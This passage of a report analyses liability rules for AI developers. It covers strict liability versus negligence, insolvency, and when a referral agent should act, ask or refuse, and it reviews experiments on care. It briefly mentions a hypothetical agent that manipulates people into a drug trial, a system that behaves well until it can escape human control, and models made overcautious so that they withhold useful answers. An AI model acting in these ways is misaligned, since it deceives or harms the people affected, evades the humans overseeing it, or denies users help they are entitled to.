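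Parisi's third claim is that safer products become cheaper and drive out dangerous ones, even if buyers know nothing about safety. Suppose a rival agent costs 50 cents more to make but halves the residual loss to $1. The extra production cost and liability together add $1.50 to the rival's price, while liability adds $2 to the original's, so the hospital saves money by buying the safer agent. This works only if developers can pay for the harm. A developer that could pay only $1,000 of each $10,000 loss would add 20 cents for liability, and its leaky agent would be the cheapest on the market.

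The last claimed effect is on how much the agent is used. A charge of $2 a task would send the $3 referrals back to the clerks, but a yearly fee would not. Parisi expects competition to produce charges based on use, such as a toll per mile. A single average charge would still be too low for a hospital with a chaotic directory and too high for one with a tidy directory. Parisi accepts that the rule is second best and that, when no price links the parties, the right choice depends on whose precautions matter most in practice.

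Guerra, Parisi and Pi treated the manufacturer as one company that develops, programs and produces the robot. Most agents have more than one developer, so the rule would also need a way to decide which of them pays.

### Damages paid to the state

Charging the manufacturer does not fix incentives when both sides of an accident cause harm and suffer it. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (a 2019 working paper published in 2020), Shavell considers a world in which all cars drive themselves. Two cars collide, and the people in them, A and B, each lose $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000.

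If A and B are strictly liable to each other, A pays B $25,000 and receives $25,000 from B. Each ends up $25,000 worse off, as if there were no liability. Each therefore treats an accident as half as costly as it is, travels too much and is willing to pay too little for a safe car.

Strict liability for the manufacturers has the same result. A's manufacturer compensates B and passes on the expected cost as a charge per mile, and B's manufacturer does the same for A. A now pays for B's loss through the charge but is compensated for A's own, so an accident still costs A $25,000. A fault rule for manufacturers improves safety, because they meet the standard of care to avoid liability, but people still travel too far.

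Shavell proposes that the manufacturer pay the damages to the state. A and B then each pay $25,000 through the mileage charge and bear their own loss of $25,000, so each takes the full $50,000 into account. This result assumes that the two losses are equal, but Shavell finds that strict liability between the parties makes little difference even when the losses are unequal.

The referral case does not need this remedy, because the patient does not harm the hospital. The case of the two companies whose negotiating agents leak each other's secrets is a closer match. If each company lost $25,000, the payments they owed each other under ordinary strict liability would cancel out in the same way, but payments to the state would not.

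Gerhard Wagner, replying in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, thinks lawmakers are highly unlikely to adopt such a rule, under which victims would get nothing, and says that Shavell admits this. Wagner adds that if the theory were sound, liability systems would have developed in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years, since their basic feature is that one party compensates another.

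Companies can also have a financial reason to hide leaks. Two companies that kept quiet about a mutual leak would lose $25,000 each, while reporting it would cost each of them $50,000. A leak is easier to hide than a collision on a public road, because the two companies may be the only ones who know about it.

### Parties that cannot pay

Every rule so far assumes that whoever is liable can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when they cannot. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability just like one that causes $30,000. The person will therefore do too many risky things and may take too little care.

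Suppose a small company runs the referral agent and a patient can collect only A dollars for each leak, although the leak costs $10,000. Under strict liability, the company's expected cost per task is

- without the filter: A ÷ 1,000
- with the filter: $2 + A ÷ 5,000

The filter is cheaper only if A is more than $2,500. Under negligence, the company pays A ÷ 1,000 without the filter and $2 with it, so it installs the filter if A is more than $2,000.

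| Amount collectible per leak | Cost without the filter | Cost with the filter, strict liability | Cost with the filter, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1.50 | $2.30 | $2.00 |
| $2,200 | $2.20 | $2.44 | $2.00 |
| $3,000 | $3.00 | $2.60 | $2.00 |
| $10,000 | $10.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |

With $2,200 in assets, the company installs the filter only under negligence. Under strict liability, the $2 filter removes four-fifths of the company's expected damages, because one leak in five still happens and the company pays for it. Under negligence, the filter removes all of them, because a company that takes due care isn't liable for the remaining leaks. Shavell proves more generally, in a model where care takes effort instead of money, that an injurer needs fewer assets to take the efficient level of care under negligence than under strict liability.

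This advantage applies only to care. At $3,000, the company installs the filter under both rules, but it counts the cost of a task as $2.60 under strict liability and $2 under negligence, when the true cost is $4. It therefore takes on too much work under both rules, and more under negligence.

Even the result about care depends on how injurers pay for their precautions. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence. A strictly liable company that goes bankrupt after an accident would have lost the money it spent on care anyway. A careful company under negligence keeps its assets, so it bears the full cost of its care. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* concludes that negligence can do worse than, as well as, or better than strict liability. The thresholds in the referral example hold because A stays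 the same whether or not the company buys the filter.

Ramakrishnan applies the argument to very large harms. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of property damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, in which case it would survive. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can use this argument to win support for safety measures, and that strict liability would take the argument away.

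His second example has enough numbers to test the claim. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes for a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars, and the last column assumes that the developer loses all its assets if the catastrophe happens.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus expected loss to the developer |
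|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer picks the basic one. Negligence works better than strict liability if courts treat the advanced programme as due care, because the developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing, rather than face the $60 million it otherwise would. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer would rather run the basic one and risk its assets. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger programmes. On his figures, it can lead the developer to adopt only the advanced one, and only if courts do not require the comprehensive one.

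### Remedies for insolvency

Shavell's 1986 article reviews several remedies, of which compulsory insurance is the most familiar. Few companies with small assets would choose to buy full cover. Someone with $30,000 who insured against a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. If the law requires cover for the full $10,000 and the insurer can see whether the company uses the filter, the premium is $10 a task without the filter and $2 with it. The company then installs the filter and, under strict liability, takes on only tasks worth more than $4.

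If the insurer cannot tell whether the company has installed the filter, it charges the same premium either way, and the company saves $2 by leaving the filter out. An uninsured company with $3,000 at stake would have installed it. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear power company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its operators, the company may train them less than it would with its own $200 million at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion about insurers that cannot observe care. An insurer would have as much trouble as a court in judging an AI developer's training methods.

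Another remedy is to bar companies from an activity unless they have a minimum level of assets. The objection is that this excludes companies that could pay for the harm they are likely to do. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but whose expected losses are only about $100,000 because accidents are rare. A company willing to pay $100,000 ought to be able to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would stop it if it had less.

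The law can also extend liability to owners or suppliers with more money, for instance by making a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes. Shavell thinks this reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A supplier often lacks that control. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university a copy of its model to adapt for diagnosing rare diseases. The university adapts it carelessly, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. He doubts any court would hold the developer liable unless it had reason to suspect the university would be careless, and he fears a strict rule would deter developers from such projects. American courts have hesitated for similar reasons to make the manufacturer of a sound component pay for a defective product built around it. In a 2012 case, California's Supreme Court doubted that a manufacturer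 could insure against the unknown hazards of every product that might be used with its own.

These difficulties lead some authors to prefer safety rules set in advance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) argues for them because companies working with AI may be judgment-proof, and warns that liability could deter data providers, operators and software engineers too much. Ramakrishnan also calls for advance regulation of the most powerful systems. Shavell objects that safety rules, like negligence, leave companies with too much incentive to engage in the activity. The regulator must also know which precautions to require.

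Gabriel Weil, whose argument about negligence Ramakrishnan disputes, wants to keep liability as the main tool. *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system causes a modest harm that shows it could have caused an uninsurable one. Weil imagines an agent running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate the people harmed and also pay for the larger risk that the agent's deceit had revealed. It would thus face the cost of a catastrophe before one happened, while it could still pay.

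The proposal works only if near misses are far more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion and no company could pay more than $10 billion in one case. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, an award of $5 billion in each would cover the full cost. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $500 billion, fifty times what any company could pay. Weil acknowledges this limit and says that if near misses proved rare, a system of advance approval like the one for new drugs might be needed. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that had not happened, and Weil wants safety researchers to develop methods for doing so.

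He notes that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, but such a system would produce no near misses to punish. Developers would also have a strong reason to settle minor cases quietly, since any one of them could lead to an award far larger than the harm done. Ramakrishnan already expects ordinary liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and punitive damages for near misses would discourage them further.

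## When a liable developer would have an agent act, ask or refuse

An AI agent pays no damages, so liability affects its behavior only through the people who design it. A developer that has to pay for leaks must decide in advance when the agent should send a document on its own, when it should ask a person, and when it should refuse. Given a few numbers, the theory provides a rule for choosing among these.

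### The rule under strict liability

Suppose that sending a document is worth $5, and that the developer collects all of this through its price. A document that reaches the wrong recipient does $10,000 of harm. Before sending, the agent can ask a member of the hospital's staff to confirm the address. Asking takes up $1 of their time, which the developer bears because the hospital will pay that much less for the agent. It corrects nine wrong addresses in ten. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has the wrong address. On each document, a strictly liable developer can expect to make

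- 5 − 10,000 × *p* dollars if the agent sends it alone
- 4 − 1,000 × *p* dollars if the agent asks first
- nothing if the agent refuses

Asking saves 9,000 × *p* dollars in expected damages and costs $1, so it is worthwhile once *p* is above 1/9,000. The errors that staff miss still cost 1,000 × *p* dollars, which uses up the remaining $4 when *p* reaches 1/250. The developer will therefore have the agent send without asking below 1/9,000, ask between 1/9,000 and 1/250, and refuse above 1/250.

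| Chance of a wrong address | Send alone | Ask first | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $4.50 | $3.95 | $0 | Send alone |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$5.00 | $3.00 | $0 | Ask |
| 1 in 100 | −$95.00 | −$6.00 | $0 | Refuse |

More generally, let *b* be the value of sending the document, *a* the cost of asking, *s* the share of errors that asking corrects and *H* the harm from an error. The agent should start asking when *p* exceeds *a* ÷ (*s* × *H*) and start refusing when *p* exceeds (*b* − *a*) ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *H*). Asking is never worthwhile if it costs more than *s* × *b*, which is $4.50 here.

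An agent that could not ask would have to refuse every document with an error chance above 1 in 2,000. An agent that can ask can take on documents eight times as risky, but this depends on the staff paying attention. If they saw so many requests that they began approving some without looking, and caught only half the errors, the agent would have to refuse above 1 in 1,250. A needless question can therefore cost more than the dollar it takes to answer, because it adds to the number of requests the staff must check.

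The rule also requires the agent to know roughly how likely it is to be wrong. If it puts the chance of error at 1 in 10,000 when the true figure is 1 in 1,000, it sends the document without asking and the developer loses $5 on average, when asking would have earned $3. A strictly liable developer bears that $8 difference, so it has good reason to check the agent's confidence against how often the agent has been wrong.

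### The rule under negligence

Under negligence, the result depends on which decisions the court examines. If it considers only whether the agent should have asked, the developer is careless when the agent sends a document without asking and *p* is above 1/9,000. The agent therefore asks in all those cases, and the developer owes nothing for the errors that staff miss. The developer earns $4 on each of these documents however high *p* is, so the agent never refuses. If one address in ten is wrong, one document in a hundred still goes astray after asking, and patients bear an expected loss of $100 per document so that the developer can earn $4.

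Suppose instead that the court also considers whether the agent should have sent the document at all. Sending it when *p* is above 1/250 is then careless, even if the agent asked first. The developer would owe more than the $4 it earns, so it has the agent refuse, and the thresholds match those under strict liability. Patients still bear the remaining loss under negligence, whereas the developer bears it under strict liability.

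Ramakrishnan gives good reasons to expect courts to examine a decision to release a model. A decision to send one referral is harder to examine, because the court would need to know how likely the address was to be wrong at the time. Unless the agent records its estimate, the court can establish whether the agent asked more easily than it can establish that likelihood. Under an intent-based rule, the court would consider neither question, and the developer gains by having the agent send everything without asking.

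Legislatures could settle some of the standard in advance. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (Rachum-Twaig, 2020) proposes duties to monitor AI-based robots, including software, build in emergency brakes and keep supplying patches. Anyone who failed in these duties would be liable, and a claimant would have to prove negligence against anyone who met them. Rachum-Twaig thinks courts would struggle to find the right level of care for AI and that strict liability could overburden makers who cannot foresee what their robots will do. An emergency brake would let the hospital stop an agent that had started sending records to the wrong clinic, but a developer could meet all three duties with an agent that never refused a document.

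### Permissions, tasks and irreversible acts

The less a mistake costs, the more freely the agent can act. Suppose the developer limits the agent to the cardiac part of each record, so that a wrong delivery does $2,000 of harm instead of $10,000. The agent can then send a document without asking if the chance of error is at most 1 in 1,800, and ask first if the chance is higher but no more than 1 in 50. At an error chance of 1 in 1,000, the developer's expected profit rises from $3.00 to $3.80 a document, so a strictly liable developer would spend up to 80 cents a document to narrow the agent's access. The thresholds would rise in the same way if courts compensated only part of the loss, but patients would be no safer.

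A developer will decide which tasks to offer based on their value as well as their risk. A document worth $50 would justify asking up to an error chance of nearly 1 in 20, so a developer might let the agent handle urgent referrals to unfamiliar clinics but not routine newsletters to the same addresses. The developer might also charge more to a hospital whose directory was full of near-identical names, or refuse to serve it. Ramakrishnan expects liability to influence which markets developers enter. Some people who use consumer chatbots have mental health problems, so selling to consumers probably exposes a developer to more claims than selling an equally profitable service to businesses. He thinks negligence liability reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it.

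Reversible acts do less harm on average. If the agent sends a link instead of a file, and staff withdraw four out of five misdirected links before anyone opens them, the expected harm from a wrong address falls to $2,000. The agent can then send without asking as freely as the agent with narrow access.

Suppose instead that the agent is deleting a set of records and a mistake would do $1 million of harm, with the other numbers unchanged. The agent should act alone only if its error rate is below 1 in 900,000, and should refuse if the rate is above 1 in 25,000. To be 95% sure that the rate was below the lower threshold, the developer would need about 2.7 million trials without an error. Few developers could run that many realistic trials, so a strictly liable one would do better to require a person's approval for every such deletion or withhold the permission to delete.

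### When outsiders benefit

So far the developer has collected the whole value of each document. Suppose that outsiders who pay it nothing gain $3 more, perhaps because the patient is treated sooner and the heart clinic doesn't have to follow up to get the record. If the agent asks first, sending the document is worth 7 − 1,000 × *p* dollars to everyone together, so the agent should refuse only when *p* is above 7 in 1,000. A strictly liable developer still has it refuse above 4 in 1,000. At 5 in 1,000, sending the document after asking would bring a net gain of $2, but the agent refuses because the developer would lose $1. The agent should still start asking at 1/9,000, because outsiders gain the $3 whether it asks or not.

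In *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, Hylton (2008) makes the choice of rule depend on how far people impose similar risks on one another, and on how far an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, fall on others. In the example, when a court considers only whether the agent asked, a careful developer ignores both the $3 that outsiders gain and the 1,000 × *p* dollars they can expect to lose. When *p* is 3 in 1,000, the two are equal, so the $4 the developer earns is the document's net value to everyone. When the expected loss is far larger than the gain, strict liability comes closer to the right answer.

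The two rules also lead to errors of different sizes. When a strictly liable developer refuses too often, the loss is at most $3 a document, the amount outsiders would have gained. Under negligence, a developer that only has to ask can cause much larger losses. If one address in ten is wrong, each document it sends causes a net loss of $93. Negligence produces exactly the right result only if the court considers the decision to send and counts the $3 gain to outsiders.

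Ramakrishnan thinks external benefits are a strong reason to reject a general rule of strict liability for AI, and his best examples concern answers to questions. He accepts that a developer might reasonably have to pay, without proof of fault, when a medical chatbot invents something plainly false. But a chatbot that helps doctors will sometimes suggest a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and a patient may die as a result. If the developer had to pay every time, it might never offer a feature that helps many other patients.

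Another of Ramakrishnan's examples is a user who asks which doses of a common medicine are safe. If the developer were liable whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would train the model to withhold the information far more often than it should. Under negligence, the developer would be liable only if giving the answer was unjustified. Ramakrishnan sees a hint of the same concern in the principles Anthropic publishes for its model Claude, which contrast frank help with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

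An old reply to this comes from *Powell v. Fall* (1880), in which an English court held that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it causes, its use "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". The argument works if the owner's earnings reflect the machine's full value, but sometimes they don't. Vaccines, for example, protect people who never pay for them, and Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some vaccines off the American market or reduced their supply. He adds that a developer can stay in business and still make its model too reluctant to answer particular questions.

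Shavell would keep strict liability and add subsidies for the outside benefits. Gabriel Weil made the same argument about AI in 2024, suggesting grants, tax credits and prizes for development that benefits others. In the referral example, a payment of $3 for each document sent would raise the developer's threshold for refusing from 4 in 1,000 to the ideal level of 7 in 1,000. A grant of $10 million would leave the threshold at 4 in 1,000, because the developer would keep the money whether or not the agent sent the next document.

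Ramakrishnan replies that only payments aimed at specific capabilities would work, an objection that also applied to Herbosch's subsidies. If the agent also sent advertisements, which benefit no outsiders, a flat $3 payment would lead it to send them up to 7 in 1,000 when it should stop at 4. Ramakrishnan also considers having the state pay part of the damages after a lawsuit. He thinks this would amount to a public compensation scheme for injuries caused by AI, and that making people sue a developer to use it would be wasteful.

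The rejoinder is persuasive for a chatbot, since the benefit of an answer varies from question to question and users rarely pay by the answer. It is weaker for the referral agent, because the hospital pays for each document to arrive and the price it pays probably reflects most of the benefit. Negligence also requires someone to value the gains to outsiders, but a court does this only for the cases that reach it, whereas a subsidy requires a figure for every document. Courts can get the figure wrong too, and Ramakrishnan accepts that mistakes and legal costs could make developers too cautious even under negligence. He suggests that judges dismiss more of these claims early, for instance by ruling that the developer owed no duty of care.

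### Testing, logging and disclosure

To follow any of these rules, a developer has to find out how often its agent is wrong. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages this testing, because the results can help claimants prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same disincentive, but regulators push them to test and disclose. Writing in 2026, he saw no comparable regime for AI developers.

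The effect depends on the liability rule and the kind of evidence. Suppose one document in four has an ambiguous address and a 1 in 100 chance of error, while the rest have a 1 in 100,000 chance. Until the developer runs a test that tells the two kinds apart, it knows only the average chance, about 1 in 400, so the agent asks about every document. After the test, the agent sends the clear ones without asking and refuses the ambiguous ones. Assuming the court examines the decision to send as well as the decision to ask, the developer's average profit per document changes as follows.

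| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1.49 | $3.68 |
| Negligence, judged on what the developer knew | $4.00 | $3.75 |
| Negligence, judged on what a test would have shown | $1.50 | $3.75 |

Under strict liability, the test is worth about $2.18 a document to the developer, which would otherwise pay for the leaks the test prevents. If courts judge the developer only on what it knew, the test leaves it 25 cents a document worse off, because it can no longer send the ambiguous documents without being careless. Courts can remove this incentive not to test by asking what the developer should have known, but only if they learn that the test was possible.

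Strict liability can, however, discourage a developer from keeping logs. Suppose a patient can always prove which agent leaked a document if the developer keeps logs, but only half the time if it doesn't. If the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a document and the developer pays $1,000 for each proven leak, a strictly liable developer expects to pay $1 a document with logs and 50 cents without them. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing in either case if its agent asked when it should have, and the logs are its best proof that the agent asked.

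Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the discouragement is worse under strict liability in one respect and under negligence in another, and that replacing negligence with strict liability would at most solve part of the problem. Even a strictly liable company would fear evidence that it had known of a danger, because juries could still award punitive damages or larger sums for pain and suffering.

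*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. This is plausible under negligence, where a record of careful testing is a defence. Under strict liability, the record would help mainly against punitive damages.

Liability can also reveal information through lawsuits. A claimant who has to prove carelessness will look for internal documents. Private lawsuits have helped start car recalls, according to research that Ramakrishnan cites. Under strict liability, claimants would have less reason to look, but still some, because proof of serious fault increases the award. Several complaints against OpenAI over users' deaths already allege that the company cut its safety testing short. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

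Legislatures could penalize developers for staying silent about harm. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer loses a case and had failed to discover or disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had no such investigators. In the logging example, if a court doubled the damages whenever logs were missing, a developer that expected to lose half its cases would gain nothing by leaving them out. But these penalties apply only after somebody has sued and won, so they do little about harm that nobody traces to the developer. Partly because Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough, he also wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' testing before any harm occurs.

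### Agents that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct approach, in which the law would place duties on AI agents themselves and require developers, at least where the stakes are high, to design agents that refuse illegal orders. These duties would not necessarily come with rights or legal personality. The paper argues that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, it would be reasonable to require it to retract its blade.

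They intend this to supplement liability and see the greatest need for it in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from paying damages. If a doctor told the referral agent to send a patient's psychiatric history to the patient's employer, a law-following agent would refuse, however much the doctor offered to pay. Under strict liability alone, a developer would let the agent comply if the price covered the expected damages.

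A wrong address is a harder case because the agent does not know it is about to break a rule. An agent that never risked an unlawful disclosure would never send anything, since *p* is never zero. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how strictly an agent should follow the law, but they doubt that it should avoid every act that might turn out to be illegal. They consider having the agent predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance of bribing the judge or hiding evidence. This would give a probability that the act is illegal, but someone would still have to decide how high a probability is acceptable. For accidental leaks, the thresholds under strict liability are one way to set that limit.

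Many laws also depend on what a person knew or intended. The proposal includes several ways to judge this for an agent. A court could treat an agent as knowing whatever information its user gave it. It could also read the reasoning the agent wrote before acting, although that text may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. In the future, researchers may learn to identify an agent's goals from its internal workings.

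O'Keefe and colleagues suspect that for many purposes it is unnecessary to establish what an agent knows or intends. For example, if a law forbids obtaining property by knowingly making false statements, an agent that never makes a false statement to obtain property complies with it, whatever its state of mind. Alternatively, the legal test could be whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm.

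If the referral agent only had to avoid intentional leaks, it could send every document without asking. If the wrongful act alone counted, with no margin for error, it would have to refuse every document. A reasonable-person test falls between the two and is close to negligence, so the agent can follow the law without any notion of intent, provided someone sets the level of care.

An agent left to decide for itself when to ask could decide badly. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) describes a study in which human jurors judged carelessness more by how common a precaution was than by its cost and effectiveness, and language models did the same. An agent with this habit would ask when other agents usually asked, even if *p* was far below 1/9,000 or far above 1/250. Some workshop participants also worried that placing duties on agents would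 draw attention away from their developers. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically examines the legal basis for giving agents duties and whether developers can reliably train agents to follow the law.

Ramakrishnan's article on tort law offers a way to keep the developer responsible. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, he would let the injured person's claim go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. He suggests that courts could do the same when a model violates a clear expectation of safety, which would probably cover sending a psychiatric history to the wrong clinic. The developer could still win by showing that it took reasonable care, for example with a log of the question its agent asked the hospital's staff.

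## Experiments and industry data on strict liability

The theory assumes that injurers calculate their expected costs and choose the cheapest option. It predicts that they will take no care when they are not liable, and the efficient amount under either strict liability or a well-set negligence rule. Economists have tested these predictions on students in laboratories, where they can see every precaution. Precautions are hard to observe elsewhere, which Guerra and Parisi give as one reason the evidence is still scant. Studies of real industries mostly compare the number of spills, deaths or patents before and after a change in the law.

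### Care in the laboratory

Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, ran the earliest of these experiments. Subjects chose from a wide range of amounts to spend on making an accident less likely. Under negligence, they kept steadily to the standard of care for 35 rounds, as long as the experimenters set it at the efficient level or not far above. Under strict liability, they spent too much at first and too little by the end. McAdams (1998), in an encyclopedia review of experiments on law, notes that theory had not predicted this difference. But the experiment had no victims, so only the injurer could lose money from an accident.

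In 1992, the same two economists studied accidents that both the injurer and the victim could help prevent. Participants mostly behaved as predicted, except that a negligence rule worked better when careless victims lost their claims.

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) added real victims and a condition without liability in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*. They recruited 192 students at the University of Jena in Germany, who first earned their money by adding up numbers. Each injurer held 40 units and faced a 5% chance of an accident in each round. Spending one unit on safety cut that chance to 1%. If an accident happened, a passive victim lost everything they had. All subjects made their decisions as injurers and learned only afterwards which role they had.

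| | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of rounds with care | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average share of rounds with care | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| Subjects who almost always took care | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| Subjects who almost never took care | 27% | 8% | 10% |

Subjects took more care under both rules than under no liability, and the small difference between the two rules was not statistically significant. Liability mainly changed the behavior of subjects who described themselves as more selfish. They took less care than the others without liability and about as much with it.

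Liability had a much smaller effect than predicted, perhaps because little money was at stake. Under strict liability, when the victim had 30 units to lose, spending one unit on safety saved the injurer 1.2 units in expected damages, a net gain of about three euro cents.

*Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) reports the opposite error, with strictly liable injurers spending too much on precaution. The main experiment, in Bonn, had 308 subjects, half of them injurers. Each injurer had 750 points and could spend up to 240 of them to lower the chance of an accident from 100% to as little as 20%. An accident cost the victim 300 points, of which a strictly liable injurer paid 270. A strictly liable injurer's expected loss was lowest at 45 points of spending, and the pair's combined expected loss was lowest at 60. Strictly liable injurers spent 125 points on average, and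 four in five spent more than 45. Without liability, injurers spent 49 points on average, although a third spent nothing.

Taking too much care cost injurers little in this experiment. An injurer who spent 120 points on care could expect to lose about 236 points in care and damages combined, compared with about 221 for one who spent 45. The difference was worth roughly 30 cents at the experiment's exchange rate.

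Mittlaender's *Retaliation, Remedies, and Torts* found a third pattern. Injurers could spend up to 40 points to reduce a loss that occurred half the time, and victims could then spend points to punish them. Every point a victim spent took four from the injurer. Injurers took the predicted level of care under strict liability but more than the law required under negligence. Under negligence, injurers who took the required care owed nothing, so their victims went uncompensated and often punished them anyway. Taking extra care reduced the losses that provoked this punishment.

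The range of choices explains part of the apparent contradiction between these results, because mistakes pull average care towards the middle of the range. Angelova and colleagues estimate that their subjects went against their own preference in about 15% of decisions. Their subjects could only take care or not, so under liability every mistake counted as too little care. In the Bonn experiment, the cheapest choice was close to the bottom of the range, so mistakes mostly meant too much care. Mittlaender's efficient level, 20 points out of a possible 40, was exactly in the middle. Differences between rules within one experiment are therefore better evidence than whether care was above or below the efficient level.

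### Injurers who cannot pay in full

Angelova and colleagues also tested whether people take less care when they cannot cover the whole loss. In half the sessions, the victim had 50 units, more than the injurer could ever pay. Under strict liability, subjects took care in 64% of rounds in these sessions, compared with 68% when they could pay in full. Under negligence, the figures were 72% and 69%. Neither difference was significant.

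The judgment-proof model predicted this result. With these numbers, taking care stops being worthwhile only when an injurer has less than 25 units to lose under strict liability, or less than 20 under negligence, and every injurer had at least 35. The experiment suggests that a company that could pay 70% or 80% of a loss may be as careful as one that could pay it all. It doesn't show how careful a company would be if it could pay only a tenth.

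In the experiment in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* (Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, 2022), subjects acted as two firms that jointly caused a harm and could each invest in reducing it. Insolvency led to too little investment, and the firms' relative solvency determined which of two rules for dividing the damages worked better. In a chain of AI developers and deployers, a rule that suits a rich developer and a poor deployer may therefore not suit two companies of equal size.

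### Weak enforcement and concern for others

In all these experiments, people took some care even when it gained them nothing. In *Laws and Norms* (2019), Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet tested whether the law strengthens this concern for others. They ran 20 rounds with 196 participants in Québec and Strasbourg, in groups of four that changed every round. Each participant could take a harmless action worth 6 units or a harmful one that cost each of the other three 4 units. The harmful action was worth 14, 16, 20 or 22 units to the participant, set by a random draw that only they could see. It benefited the group as a whole only at 20 or 22, when the participant's extra gain over the harmless action exceeded the 12 units lost by the others.

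Under strict liability, participants compensated the others whenever they did harm, while under negligence they paid only if the harmful action had not been worthwhile for the group. The experimenters always enforced the rule in some sessions and enforced it only half the time in others. Without any law, participants took the harmful action 88% of the time when it was worth 14 to them and 97% of the time when it was worth 16. The table shows how often participants chose the harmful action.

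| Value to the participant | Worthwhile for the group? | Strict, always enforced | Negligence, always enforced | Strict, enforced half the time | Negligence, enforced half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | No | 10% | 15% | 42% | 54% |
| 16 | No | 18% | 15% | 64% | 75% |
| 20 | Yes | 83% | 94% | 84% | 99% |
| 22 | Yes | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99% |

When the law was enforced only half the time, a selfish participant would always do harm, since even the 14-unit action left 8 units after expected damages, compared with 6 for the harmless one. Many participants held back anyway, and more did so under strict liability than under negligence. Deffains and colleagues estimate that participants would give up 28 cents to spare the others a dollar of loss without any law, 37 cents under negligence, and 50 cents under strict liability. When the researchers allowed for differences between individuals,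 both rules still raised this amount, but the gap between strict liability and negligence was no longer significant.

Strict liability also deterred some participants from actions that were worthwhile for the group. When the action was worth 20, about one participant in six refused it, although they would have gained 2 units after compensating everyone. External benefits cannot explain this caution, because these participants would have kept the whole gain.

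Either rule can perform better, depending on enforcement. When enforcement was certain, the group lost an average of about 0.36 units per decision to wrong choices under strict liability and 0.29 under negligence, treating the four values as equally likely. When enforcement was uncertain, it lost about 0.85 under strict liability and 0.93 under negligence. The experiment also made negligence easier to apply than it would be in practice, because the computer knew what the action was worth to each participant. Shavell doubts that courts can obtain this information.

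A rule can change behavior even if nobody enforces it. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes an experiment by Theodore Eisenberg and Christoph Engel in which announcing the socially desirable level of a risky activity significantly reduced that activity. Adding blame and then damages at later stages had further effects. Deffains and colleagues report that the informal effects appeared even without a human victim.

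### Who receives the money

Shavell's proposal that makers of self-driving cars pay damages to the state assumes that injurers care only about how much they pay. Baumann and colleagues tested this by having some injurers pay a 270-point fine to a charity while others paid their victims the same amount. Those who paid the fine spent 99 points on care, about a fifth less than the 125 spent by those who paid their victims. They may have felt less bad than expected about leaving victims with nothing because the money went to a charity. When the experimenters instead shared the fines among all the participants, the difference in care was no longer significant.

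An older study by Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman, which Baumann and colleagues discuss, points the other way. Feldman and Teichman asked people whether they would produce a harmful fertilizer, and more said they would if the payment went to the people harmed, perhaps because it then seemed like a price. Their subjects described what they would do, whereas the injurers in Bonn spent their own money. But the Bonn injurers who paid fines still spent more than the efficient 60 points, so the Bonn result is a modest objection to Shavell's proposal.

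### Spills, wells and small companies

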